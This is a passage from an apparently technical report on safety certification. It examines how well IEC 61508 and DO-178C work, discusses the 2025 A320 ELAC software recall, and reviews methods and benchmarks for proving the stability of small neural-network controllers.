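In its draft of the standard's third edition, IEC (2025) acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but it still lets developers claim that a function has reached its target if they have met all the requirements. For software, a SIL 2 claim therefore mainly means that the programmers used the methods prescribed for SIL 2, not that anyone has measured a failure rate below 1 in 100. Lundteigen similarly describes the SIL as a way of setting how much effort goes into a system, alongside the calculated failure probability.

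Testing could measure how often a system fails at the lower levels. To show with 95% confidence that a shutdown fails less than 5 times in 1,000, engineers would need about 600 realistic demands without a failure. But a continuous function at SIL 4 would need 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years for a single system. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) also gives the 300-million-hour figure. A system can also pass every test and still be dangerous if engineers derive the tests from a mistaken specification.

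### HSE's 34 incidents

HSE examined the causes of real control-system failures in its booklet *Out of Control* (2003), which is unrelated to Perrier's paper of the same title. It describes 12 incidents in detail and summarizes another 22. The incidents include a fatal crushing, amputations, gas releases and a drilling rig that began to list. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004) reports the main causes. The incident counts below are calculated from the percentages.

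| Main cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

By these figures, the main mistake in 65% of cases came before the system entered normal service. Neither a stability proof nor a correct program can remove the most common cause.

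HSE says the study's analysis has not changed since the first edition in 1995, three years before IEC 61508 appeared, so it can't show how well the standard works. HSE considers the lessons still valid, but the booklet does not repeat the analysis with newer incidents.

The cases were also not a random sample. HSE said it wanted to raise awareness with incidents that show how people could have prevented obvious defects, which favours cases with a clear human mistake. The categories also favour human mistakes, because each one is a stage of work and none is for parts that wore out. Even in a random sample, 15 cases out of 34 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 29% to 61%.

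Other sources give some support for the importance of specification. *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, by the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway, cites evidence that mistakes in requirements are a bigger problem than mistakes in implementing them. MCAS, whose hazard grade was mistaken, also fits this pattern.

### Whether the standard makes plants safer

No study appears to have compared the accident rates of plants built to IEC 61508 with those of similar plants built without it. In *Standards and Reform*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, Ladkin (2015) could not think of a system that anyone had developed both with and without risk analysis to compare the results. Ladkin's point was that very little would be left in standards if they could contain only methods with that kind of evidence, not that risk analysis should be abandoned.

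It is hard to tell whether the standard works, mainly because serious accidents are rare. A thousand plants like the one in the example would together average one rupture per century if they all met the target. If the standard failed badly and ruptures were ten times more frequent, they would average one per decade, so it could take decades to notice the difference. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about critical software in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, since people expect to see no failures in service whether or not the standard did any good.

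A good safety record in an industry that follows a standard is weak evidence for the standard. Graydon and Holloway point out that careful developers might comply with it and build safe systems even if compliance made little difference. Several participants in a workshop they organized thought the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software if the standards disappeared. That leaves open whether standards help weaker teams, for instance by keeping incompetent ones out or by giving assessors the power to reject a bad design.

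Fusani and Lami (2014), in *On the efficacy of safety-related software standards*, are more critical. They report from their experience as assessors that engineers sometimes write the required documents late, "to show to inspectors", instead of using them in the work. They also think a certificate can create false confidence. But confidentiality agreements prevented them from describing their cases in detail, and the clearest failure on their list is a European train project that lost money, not an accident.

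The evidence is better for the hardware. A company that tests 1,000 shutdown systems like the one in the example every year should find about ten with hidden faults. If it finds 50, it will know within a year that its assumptions were wrong. Lundteigen describes this as a normal part of operation, in which owners record failures, recalculate the probabilities, and replace equipment or test it more often. Companies can therefore check whether much of what IEC 61508 requires for random failures works, but they have no comparable check on its rules for preventing mistakes in specification and software.

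So the case for protection layers is stronger than the case for certifying them. A relief valve that opens 49 out of 50 times when needed prevents ruptures whether or not anyone follows IEC 61508, and engineers were using relays to shut plants down long before the standard was published in 1998.

### AI under the current and the next edition

The edition of IEC 61508 now in force dates from 2010. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), its software tables rate artificial intelligence "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above, because AI can make a system harder to understand, predict and verify. *AI at work* (2021) notes that the standard neither recommends AI nor advises against it at SIL 1. Developers may still use a technique rated "not recommended" if they can justify it to the assessor.

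The rule may also be narrower than it sounds. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* argues that it concerns AI that corrects faults in a running control system, which would make the system's behaviour unpredictable. The rule would then not apply to a neural network that performs the safety function itself, though the network's developers would still have to meet the standard's other requirements, including a design that people can verify and test.

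*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* says that railways do not currently use AI in functions that need high SILs. It contrasts the typical accuracy target for AI models, 80–99%, with the failure rates that the standards allow. A model that made one decision a second with 99% accuracy would make 36 errors an hour. Most of them might be harmless, but a SIL 4 function must have less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours.

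The third edition will deal with AI more directly. The 2025 draft sorts AI software into three classes by how far established safety methods can handle it. IEC 61508 alone would cover class I, while class II would also need a new specification for AI. For class III, developers could apply SILs only to the hardware that runs the software. The new edition also adds requirements for repeating old tests after software changes, according to IEC (2026), which is relevant to the second-largest group in HSE's study. Voting closed on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

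All these rules concern safety functions, so they don't prevent a company from using a learned controller for ordinary regulation, with a conventional shutdown system to protect the plant. In its guidance, HSE calls direct process control by a learning system "novel" and asks for an adequate assessment of the risks. The assessors would need to estimate how often the controller would make a shutdown necessary, which is difficult without operating experience. They would also need to recheck the list of hazards. An ordinary pressure loop usually fails by driving its valve too far open or too far shut, and a HAZOP team can work through both cases. A learned controller that moves many valves at once could bring the plant into a dangerous condition that the team never considered and provided no shutdown for.

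## DO-178C: what certification of aircraft software establishes

An airliner cannot safely shut down in flight, so regulators want evidence beforehand that its software will work. Companies usually provide it by following DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE wrote together. The FAA accepts DO-178C as one way, but not the only way, to get software approved. The first edition appeared in 1982 and the current one in 2012. Most of the evidence on how well it works concerns the 1992 edition, DO-178B, but the current edition keeps most of that text.

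### From a hazard to an assurance level

The process starts with the aircraft's functions, such as steering or managing fuel. For each function, safety engineers ask what would happen if it stopped, worked incorrectly or activated when it shouldn't. They grade the severity of the worst outcome, and that grade determines the software's design assurance level, from A to E.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Limit for that effect, per flight hour | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check |
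|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | – | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | – | 0 | 0 |

An objective is something the developer has to show, for example that the source code complies with its detailed requirements. A check is independent only if someone other than the author does it.

A catastrophic failure is one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gives one way to derive the limit on how often such a failure may occur. Suppose a fleet has 100 aircraft of the same type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, for a total of about 10 million hours, and each aircraft has 100 ways to fail catastrophically. If no such failure should happen in the life of the fleet, each kind can occur at most about once in a billion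 hours.

The same limit allows more crashes in today's larger fleets. On the same assumptions, 5,000 aircraft would fly about 500 million hours, and about 50 would crash if each of the 100 possible failures occurred at exactly the maximum rate allowed. A separate rule forbids any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic.

### From requirements to tested code

Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wing after touchdown, so that the wing stops producing lift and the wheels can brake. A system requirement might be that they deploy promptly after landing and never in flight. Engineers turn this into a high-level software requirement, for example that the computer deploys the spoilers if the pilot has armed them and the aircraft is on the ground. Low-level requirements then specify how the computer determines that the aircraft is on the ground, how often it reads each sensor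 and what it does with a faulty reading. Programmers write source code from the low-level requirements, and a compiler turns it into the program that runs on the aircraft.

Developers record links in both directions along this chain. A reviewer should be able to trace any requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and trace any line of code back to a requirement that justifies it.

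In *Explicate '78*, the NASA researchers Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. At Level D, developers must show that the high-level requirements satisfy the system requirements and that the finished program satisfies the high-level requirements. Level C adds low-level requirements between the high-level requirements and the program. Level B adds, among other things, more independent checks, and everything Level A adds to Level B increases confidence in the same conclusions.

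The whole argument assumes that the requirements contain everything needed for safety, so that a program that meets them is safe. DO-178C relies on a separate safety assessment to make that assumption true. Holloway and Graydon point out that if the requirements are dangerous, following the standard may produce a correct implementation of them. The 737 MAX's MCAS software is an example. HSE found that poor specification was the most common cause of control-system incidents, which suggests that the weakness is not limited to aircraft.

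### Four tests for three conditions

Developers write the tests from the requirements and also measure how much of the code the tests exercise. At Level C, every statement must run at least once. At Level B, every decision must also evaluate to both true and false. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, in which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

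Suppose the computer deploys the spoilers if they are armed and either both main landing-gear legs are compressed or the wheels are turning fast. Four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | Armed | Legs compressed | Wheels turning | Spoilers deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the spoilers are armed, and the outcome changes. Tests 1 and 3 isolate the legs in the same way, and tests 3 and 4 isolate the wheels.

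Two tests would be enough for Level B here, one with every condition true and one with every condition false. Both would still pass if the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or" between the legs and the wheels. Tests 1 and 4 would each expose that mistake.

Testing every combination would take 8 tests for three conditions and 1,024 for ten, while MC/DC can need as few as 11 for ten. In *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, Holloway describes MC/DC as a compromise. The committee wanted Level A developers to explore all the logic but accepted that this was impractical, so it adapted a hardware testing method that three aircraft programmes had tried on software.

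Measuring coverage can also reveal code that implements no requirement, because tests written from the requirements may never execute it. In the slides *Scientific Certification*, Rushby reports the view that the real benefit of MC/DC is that it forces developers to write very detailed requirements. He also warns in these slides that automatically generated tests can reach full coverage and still be poor at finding errors.

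No level of coverage would have helped at Warsaw in September 1993, when conditions were close to those in test 3. A Lufthansa A320 touched down on one leg on a wet runway, the other leg took several seconds to settle, and the wheels were slow to spin up on the water. The computers held back the spoilers, as specified, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, killing two people. Dewi Daniels, a software engineer who helped write DO-178C, cites Warsaw as typical. Daniels writes in *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014) that most of the airliner incidents in a compendium of computer-related cases involved software that met its requirements.

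### Why testing cannot supply a failure rate

The limits in the first table are failure rates, but the objectives are about correctness. A developer who meets all 71 objectives has not measured how often the software fails, and DO-178C does not assign the software a failure probability. Rushby calls this a conundrum because it is unclear why more evidence of correctness should justify claiming that the software fails less often.

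Measuring the failure rate directly would take far too long. If a program fails at a constant rate *r*, the chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is *e*^(−*rn*). This falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so after *n* failure-free hours, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one failure per billion hours therefore takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, more than the entire jet fleet has flown. That would take about 340,000 years on one computer, or 340 years on a thousand computers running in parallel.

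Two NASA researchers, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, argued in 1993 that no rearrangement of the tests avoids this problem. Having separate teams write two versions would shorten the testing only if the versions were known to fail independently. In that case, testing each for 100,000 hours could show that it fails less than 3 times in 100,000 hours, which would mean that both fail in the same hour less than once in a billion hours. But nobody can assume independence, and confirming it to that accuracy would take as long as testing the pair directly. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of one program failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

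Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar result, also in 1993, by asking what an engineer should believe after a period without failures. If the engineer initially has no idea of the failure rate and then sees *t* hours without a failure, the chance of another *s* hours without one is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After 10,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 10,000 is only 50%, and the chance of another billion is about 1 in 100,000. Anyone who justifiably believes that the rate is one failure in a billion hours must have had strong grounds for believing it before testing began.

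Those grounds could come from the way people wrote and checked the software. Rushby formalizes this idea, which Littlewood, Strigini and Antonia Bertolino developed, by asking how likely the software is to be perfect, meaning that it would never cause a safety failure however long it ran:

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, given imperfect)

Nuclear regulators assume that the software in a protection system is imperfect and require enough testing to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Aviation regulators in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, so their case for safety depends entirely on making imperfections unlikely.

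Rushby estimates the chance that Level A software is imperfect. Several incidents involved software that had run for far less than a billion hours, which suggests an overall failure rate of about 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. If testing of the whole aircraft keeps the chance that imperfect software fails below 1 in 1,000, Level A might leave a 1 in 10,000 chance of imperfection. This estimate is rough and mixes hourly rates with single probabilities, as Rushby partly acknowledges. It also looks too optimistic. If even five Level A programs have turned out to have dangerous flaws, the industry would need to have written about 50,000 Level A programs for the estimate to be right.

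### How well the clean record stands up

The main evidence for the standard is the accident record. Rushby writes that "no crash in passenger service has been ascribed to software error". Holloway says the same of fatal commercial accidents, and Daniels says it of hull losses in passenger service. Rushby and Holloway add that software has prevented crashes, because terrain warning systems depend on it.

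They all wrote before the 737 MAX crashes, but software had already played a part in the fatal accident at Warsaw. The claim holds only if "software error" means that a program departed from its requirements. In that sense it still appears true, leaving aside the Air India crash of 2025.

The narrow claim is still impressive. If airliners with this kind of software have flown a billion hours without such a crash, that puts the rate below about 3 per billion hours for all the software on an aircraft combined. But this is an average over many programs, including old ones whose early faults engineers have fixed, so it is weak evidence about a version released last month. Like other accident rates, it also excludes failures the crew caught.

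In 2005, for instance, a Boeing 777 pitched up near Perth after a software flaw let its navigation unit use a sensor that had already failed. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and landed normally. Daniels worries that the industry has relied on such rescues more than it realizes, and that crews are becoming less able to perform them.

Evidence about the individual levels is scarce. Companies don't publish defect rates, and Daniels knew of only one relevant comparison, in which Andy German ran automated checks on the code of the C-130J military transport. He found no significant difference in anomalies per line between Level A and Level B software. An anomaly in code is not necessarily dangerous, and Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, so the result doesn't show that the standard as a whole fails. But it doesn't support the idea that Level A software fails a hundred times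 less often than Level B software, as the limits in the table would require.

Daniels proposed an experiment in which one team would verify an open-source program to Level D and another would take the same program through Levels C, B and A, counting the defects found at each stage. This could show whether the extra work finds more mistakes, but not whether those mistakes matter in flight, and it would miss errors in the original requirements.

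The US National Research Council reached a similar position in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007). It found little solid evidence about which development methods produce dependable software. It recommended that developers state explicitly what their system must guarantee and gather evidence for those guarantees through analysis as well as testing. DO-178C requires much of the same evidence but seldom explains how it supports safety. Holloway and Graydon looked for the reasons behind the standard's objectives and often found none in the text. The committee that wrote it had broadly agreed on the requirements but disagreed, sometimes intensely, about the reasons for them.

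### Other reasons aircraft software may be safe

Rushby thinks the standard seems to work, but lists several other possible causes of the good record. Investigators examine accidents and incidents thoroughly, and their findings shape later rules. Airliners resemble one another, and big design changes come 10 or 20 years apart. A small number of experienced companies write most of the software, and Boeing and Airbus have traditionally supervised their suppliers closely. Finally, the FAA certifies only complete aircraft and engines, because many hazards come from unexpected interactions between systems that work properly on their own.

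Redundancy probably contributes as well, though it doesn't help with a flaw that all the channels share, as in the Gripen.

DO-178B introduced MC/DC in December 1992, when the A320 had been flying passengers with computer-controlled surfaces for more than four years. The record without crashes caused by software errors includes those years, so MC/DC can't be the whole explanation for it, although the fleet was small then.

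The kind of mistake that still causes failures is better evidence for the standard. Rushby reports that essentially all known flight-software failures came from poor requirements and none from programming errors. Good pilots and backup systems should limit the harm from both kinds of mistake, whereas a process that checks code against requirements should remove mainly programming errors, which fits Rushby's report. The evidence is thin because it comes from anecdotes and a small number of incident reports, and Daniels says only that "very few" incidents came from software that broke its requirements. Careful companies might also have found their programming errors without DO-178B.

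This uncertainty matters when the industry changes. Rushby was concerned that companies were outsourcing software to places without the same safety culture and supervising suppliers less closely. If aircraft software has been safe mainly because of experience and supervision rather than the standard, these changes could make it less safe even while every developer meets every objective.

### The A320 recall of November 2025

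On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigators (BEA), says that the autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds and that the event likely happened while one elevator and aileron computer (ELAC) was taking over from another. The NTSB's account, reproduced in NTSB Reports' *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025), lists minor injuries to 18 passengers and four flight attendants, although Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) reported that nobody was hurt. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and diverted to Tampa.

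Airbus traced the problem to L104, a recent version of the ELAC software, and said that intense solar radiation could corrupt its data. On 28 November it told airlines to return to the previous version, L103+, and regulators in Europe and the US made this mandatory the same day. Airlines had to make the change before an affected aircraft's next passenger flight. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reports that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected and that fewer than 100 soon remained to be fixed. The FAA estimated three hours of work for each of about 550 affected aircraft on the US register (Federal Register, 2026).

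The FAA also warned that an uncommanded elevator movement could overstress the aircraft and lead to the "loss of continued safe flight and landing". That is nearly the definition of a catastrophic failure, so software that can cause it belongs at Level A. If 6,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, they fly 18 million hours in total. If L104 had been on all of them for a full year, one upset would mean a rate about 55 times that allowed for a catastrophic failure. The comparison is loose, because a single event gives a poor estimate of a rate and this one was not catastrophic.

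Investigators have confirmed little since. The NTSB's account lists "a concern with ELAC software design" as a possible contributing factor and describes the investigation as ongoing. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) still called the ELAC malfunction a possible contributing factor.

Even the sun's role is disputed. The title of a Visual Approach newsletter article, *A320 groundings there was no solar flare*, rejects a flare as the explanation. The article points out that high-energy protons, rather than the X-rays from a flare, can flip a bit in a computer's memory. But particles from outside the solar system can flip bits too, so a quiet sun would not show that the software was free of fault.

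Engineers have known about flipped bits for decades. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that the main defence is majority voting among redundant channels. In the A380's landing gear software, Daniels and colleagues added a further defence by keeping three copies of all critical data, so that the program could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from another. Daniels suspects that L104 introduced a function that the other channels did not cross-check and that had too little protection of this kind, but calls this a guess.

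In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, one engineer is astonished that the developers had a working design and then made it worse. The same message relays a Reuters report in which Thales, the ELAC's manufacturer, said it was not responsible for the software behind the function in question. If so, the flaw may have arisen at the boundary between two companies' work, where Rushby expected close supervision by the aircraft manufacturer to help.

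The flaw got through certification, but several other safeguards worked. The autopilot recovered the aircraft, the incident led to a recall within 29 days, and airlines could return to a proven earlier version. Whether L104 counts against the narrow claim about software errors depends on documents Airbus has not published. If L104's requirements called for protection against flipped bits and the code did not provide it, the DO-178C process failed to catch the kind of mistake it is meant to catch. If nobody wrote such a requirement for the new function, the code may have passed every check correctly, as the spoiler software did before Warsaw.

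## Stability proofs for small neural-network controllers

A neural network can replace a hand-written control law. It turns measurements of the state into a command, as the pendulum controller turned tilt and speed into a push from the motor. The network's adjustable numbers, or parameters, stay fixed after training, so the network and the plant together obey a fixed set of equations, and a Lyapunov proof can apply to them. The hard part is finding the Lyapunov function. The pendulum controller had two gains, but even a small network has hundreds of parameters, and nobody can guess a Lyapunov function by looking at them.

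Researchers therefore often train a second network to be the Lyapunov function. Yarbrough and colleagues start from a finished controller and train only the Lyapunov function. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) train the controller and the Lyapunov function together, so training can also change a controller that is hard to certify. Researchers can train a network to be a barrier function in the same way.

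Many of these networks consist of ReLU neurons, each of which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. The graph of a ReLU network is therefore made of flat pieces that meet at creases.

### Train, search for a violation, repeat

Training starts from a sample of states. The computer checks at each state whether the candidate *V* is positive and whether it falls as the system moves, and adjusts the network to reduce the violations. When no violations remain in the sample, *V* may still fail at a state between the sampled ones, so a separate program, the verifier, searches the whole region for a state that breaks a condition. If it finds one, that state joins the training data and training resumes. If it proves there is none, *V* is a Lyapunov function for the region.

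The upright pendulum needs only four neurons. Suppose the first candidate is

*V* = |θ| + |ω|

which a ReLU network can produce because |*x*| is the sum of ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*). The verifier might try a tilt of 0.1 radians and a speed of −0.05, which describes a pendulum that has just started to swing back. The tilt is shrinking at 0.05 per second, but the speed is growing at 0.72 per second, so *V* is rising and the candidate fails. After more training with this state included, the network might arrive at

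*V* = |θ| + |ω + 3θ|

which works.

Researchers had been building Lyapunov functions from neural networks since at least 2006, but Chang, Roohi and Gao set the pattern for this loop in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019). They trained the controller and the Lyapunov function together and used a general-purpose logic solver as the verifier. Yarbrough and colleagues still use an adapted version of the 2019 paper's training penalty.

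The verifiers have changed more. Yarbrough and colleagues note that several earlier methods, including the 2019 one, returned a single violating state per round. Their program, Hyperlyve, returns a violating state from every part of the region where it finds a violation. In an early round on the Lorenz equations, a simplified three-variable model of convection, it found 221 violating states in about 12 seconds.

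Ledesma Martin and Pauli also reduce what the verifier has to check. They use network designs that keep *V* positive everywhere except at the target, whatever the parameters, so the verifier only has to check that *V* falls. Because training often fails when it starts with a random controller, they first train the controller to imitate a classical optimal controller for the linearized plant. They then train *V* to a rough shape for that controller before training the two together.

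Nothing guarantees that the loop will end. As with any search for a Lyapunov function, failure does not show that the system is unstable.

### Two ways to check every state

Branch and bound is one way to check a whole region. The verifier calculates a guaranteed bound on how fast *V* falls across a box of states. If the bound is not good enough, the verifier splits the box and tries again on each piece.

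The pendulum's energy function *V*, with the extra θω term, falls at the rate 10.19θ² + 6θω + 5ω². In the box where θ lies between 0.1 and 0.2 and ω between −0.2 and −0.1, the lowest possible values of the three terms are 0.102, −0.24 and 0.05, which add up to −0.088. This negative bound does not rule out a rise in *V*. It is too low because it uses θ = 0.1 in one term and θ = 0.2 in another. If the verifier halves both ranges, it gets four smaller boxes with lower bounds of 0.017, 0.034, 0.099 and 0.102. All four are positive, so *V* falls throughout the original box.

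The other way uses the regions where a ReLU network is linear. The four-neuron function *V* has four such regions, separated by the lines θ = 0 and ω = −3θ. When θ and ω + 3θ are both positive, *V* equals 4θ + ω and changes at the rate −10.19θ − 2ω. Since ω is greater than −3θ, the rate is below −4.19θ, so *V* falls. When θ is positive and ω + 3θ is negative, *V* equals −2θ − ω and changes at the rate 10.19θ + 4ω, which is below −1.81θ, so *V* falls here too. The other two regions are mirror images of these, so the proof is complete.

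Hyperlyve combines the two methods. It lists the regions by crossing from each one to its neighbours, then uses branch and bound inside each region. Because *V* is linear there, only the equations of the plant and controller still need bounding. Hyperlyve took 143 seconds to check a correct *V* for a robot arm, the hardest system that Yarbrough and colleagues tried. Two leading general-purpose verifiers, which treat the whole region as one problem and run on powerful graphics processors, had not finished after an hour. On the Lorenz equations, one of these verifiers was slightly faster than Hyperlyve.

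Yarbrough and colleagues proved that checking whether a ReLU network is a valid Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete. Roughly, a violation is easy to confirm once someone has found it, but no known method can efficiently prove in every case that there is none, and such a method is unlikely to exist.

Both approaches also have trouble at the target. The rate at which *V* falls shrinks to zero there, so rounding errors eventually outweigh it. Verifiers therefore skip a small neighbourhood of the target. Hyperlyve leaves out states within a millionth of a unit, while the tools that Yarbrough and colleagues compare it with leave out between about a ten-thousandth and a tenth. Ledesma Martin and Pauli point out that a check with such a gap does not establish asymptotic stability. In practice the gap is often harmless, and an engineer may be able to close it by analysing the linearized equations.

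### How many state variables

Hyperlyve has proved stability for systems with up to ten state variables, using a Lyapunov network of 24 neurons. The ten-variable case took 77 seconds, including training. Fossil, an earlier tool, took 642 seconds with seven variables and timed out on the eight-variable version.

The ten-variable system is easier than its size suggests, though. It models an infection spreading among ten linked groups and has no controller. Because infection levels cannot be negative and infected people cannot catch the infection again, a weighted sum of the ten levels, with suitable fixed weights, is a Lyapunov function if the infection dies out in the linearized model, so no neural network is needed. The trained network divided the ten-variable space into only 107 regions, compared with 10,868 for the three-variable Lorenz equations.

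The largest system with a neural controller was the robot arm, whose four state variables are the angles and speeds of its two joints. The controller had 256 neurons and the Lyapunov network had 42, and the whole process took 53 minutes.

Halving every side of a box produces twice as many boxes for each added variable, so two variables give 4 boxes and ten give 1,024. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) prove an upper limit on the work their branch-and-bound method needs in the worst case, and this limit grows in the same way. With their simplest bounds, making the check twice as precise can multiply the work by two for every state variable. They reduce the work in practice by limiting how sharply the network can curve, which gives tighter bounds on large boxes. They tested the method on six simulated systems,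 including a cart balancing a pole and a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane.

Yarbrough and colleagues may also overstate how much of the state space their proofs cover. They say Hyperlyve certifies the entire region it checks, but a system can leave that region while *V* is falling. For example, if the region includes tilts of up to 0.2 radians, a pendulum at 0.2 radians that is still moving outwards leaves it at once, and the proof does not apply to what happens next. Ledesma Martin and Pauli avoid this problem by finding the lowest value of *V* just outside the region and guaranteeing only the states inside with a lower value. For the same reason, the guaranteed part of the robot arm's region is probably smaller than the box Hyperlyve checked.

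### Bigger networks, smaller questions

Verifiers can handle much larger networks when the question is easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools did on thousands of problems. A tool solves a problem by proving the stated property or finding a counterexample.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Solved by the four best tools |
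|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 100%, 100%, 11%, 10% |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 100%, 100%, 100%, 92% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100%, 61.5%, 55.5%, 35% |
| CIFAR-100 image networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80%, 79%, 68.5%, 61% |
| VGG-16 image network | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100%, 89%, 83%, 83% |

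The image problems all concern small changes to particular pictures. For VGG-16, for example, a tool has to show that slightly changing certain pixels cannot change the network's answer for one picture. Small changes keep most neurons on the same linear piece of their activation functions, so the network is nearly linear over the inputs being checked. A proof for one picture does not cover other pictures, but a stability proof has to cover every state in a region, including states that nobody has sampled. This is why the control benchmarks use such small networks.

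The solve rates are therefore a poor guide to how difficulty grows with size. The transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks also exclude problems that simple methods could prove. Even the Lyapunov benchmark requires less than a full stability proof, because each of its 80 problems covers only the states between two values of *V*. The two leading tools solved all 80, while the next two found some counterexamples but no proofs.

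The safety certificates work like barrier functions. The tools proved six of the 12 certificates correct and found violations in the other six, so a trained certificate still needs to be checked.

The 100% score on vision transformers is somewhat suspect. It comes from ACT, a tool that finished tenth overall. No tool found a counterexample to any of the 200 problems, so a program that always answered "proved" would also have scored 100%. Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not expose tools that claim false proofs, and ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere. The 61.5% scored by α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, is a safer estimate of current ability. The transformers are also tiny, with two or three layers, and correctly classify only about 60% of unaltered test pictures.

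Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. In the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems and gave one wrong or unsupported answer. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it in two months. The organizers want tools to eventually output proofs that a separate, simpler program can check. Until then, a stability proof from one of these tools depends on the tool's code being correct.

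### Proofs about a learned model

All these stability proofs require equations for the plant. Yarbrough and colleagues assume that the equations are known exactly, as do Ledesma Martin and Pauli. The quadrotor benchmark replaces the equations of flight with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, because such networks are easier to check. A proof for that network covers the quadrotor only if someone also shows how far the network can differ from the quadrotor.

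Wei and colleagues use such a limit by treating the difference between the model and the plant as a disturbance of limited size and requiring *V* to fall under any such disturbance. For the four-neuron pendulum function, *V* falls at a rate of at least 1.81*V* in each region. If the model's angular acceleration is wrong by at most *e*, the error can add at most *e* to the rate at which *V* changes, so *V* must keep falling as long as it is above *e*/1.81.

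If *e* is 0.1 radians per second squared, *V* falls to about 0.055, so the pendulum ends within about 3.2 degrees of upright. The 3.2-degree bound is conservative, since a constant error of this size would shift the pendulum by only about 0.6 degrees. The proof no longer shows that the pendulum comes to rest exactly upright, but it still settles there if the error shrinks towards zero near the target and always stays below 1.81*V*.

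Obtaining the error limit is the hard part. Suppose engineers measure the plant at 20 values of each state variable. With two variables they need 400 measurements, and with ten they need about 10 trillion. They must also know how quickly the model's error can change between measurements, which no finite set of measurements can establish without a further assumption about the plant.

Statistical methods such as Gaussian-process regression, which estimates a function along with its uncertainty, can give a limit that holds with high probability, but they too assume something about how smooth the plant is. Wei and colleagues treat finding the limit as a separate problem. They also stress that a proof is no more certain than the limit it uses, so a limit that holds with 99% probability cannot prove stability with certainty. Shen's attempt to find a Lyapunov function in the record of a single flight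 had no such limit.

### What the robot-arm proof assumes

The robot arm is the most demanding neural controller in the Hyperlyve experiments, so its assumptions roughly show what these proofs currently establish. The proof assumes that the equations use the correct masses and lengths, that the controller receives the exact angle and speed of both joints, and that the motors deliver the commanded torque without delay. The check covers joint angles within 22.5 degrees of the target position and speeds up to about 0.39 radians per second, which is slow for a robot.

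Other studies relax some of these assumptions. Wei and colleagues limit the controller's commands to the actuators' range before they check stability, so their proofs account for the actuators' limits. Ledesma Martin and Pauli analyse a controller that acts in discrete steps, as a computer does, whereas the arm's proof assumes continuous control. A controller that keeps learning in service would need a new proof after each change, or one proof that covered every change it could make.

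Small learned controllers can therefore have stability proofs, at least in simulation. Learning makes the proof harder to find, but a proof for a conventional controller needs an accurate model just as much. To prove that a neural controller for a typical refinery loop is stable, an engineer would first need equations for the process, which hardly any refinery had for its PID loops either.

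## Certifying learned components in aircraft and machinery

A company needs more than a stability proof to put a neural network in an airliner. Under DO-178C, it must also trace the program to its requirements and measure how much of the code its tests exercise, both of which are hard to do for a trained network. SAE International, the US engineering standards body, published *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a gap analysis meant to find "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used" for AI.

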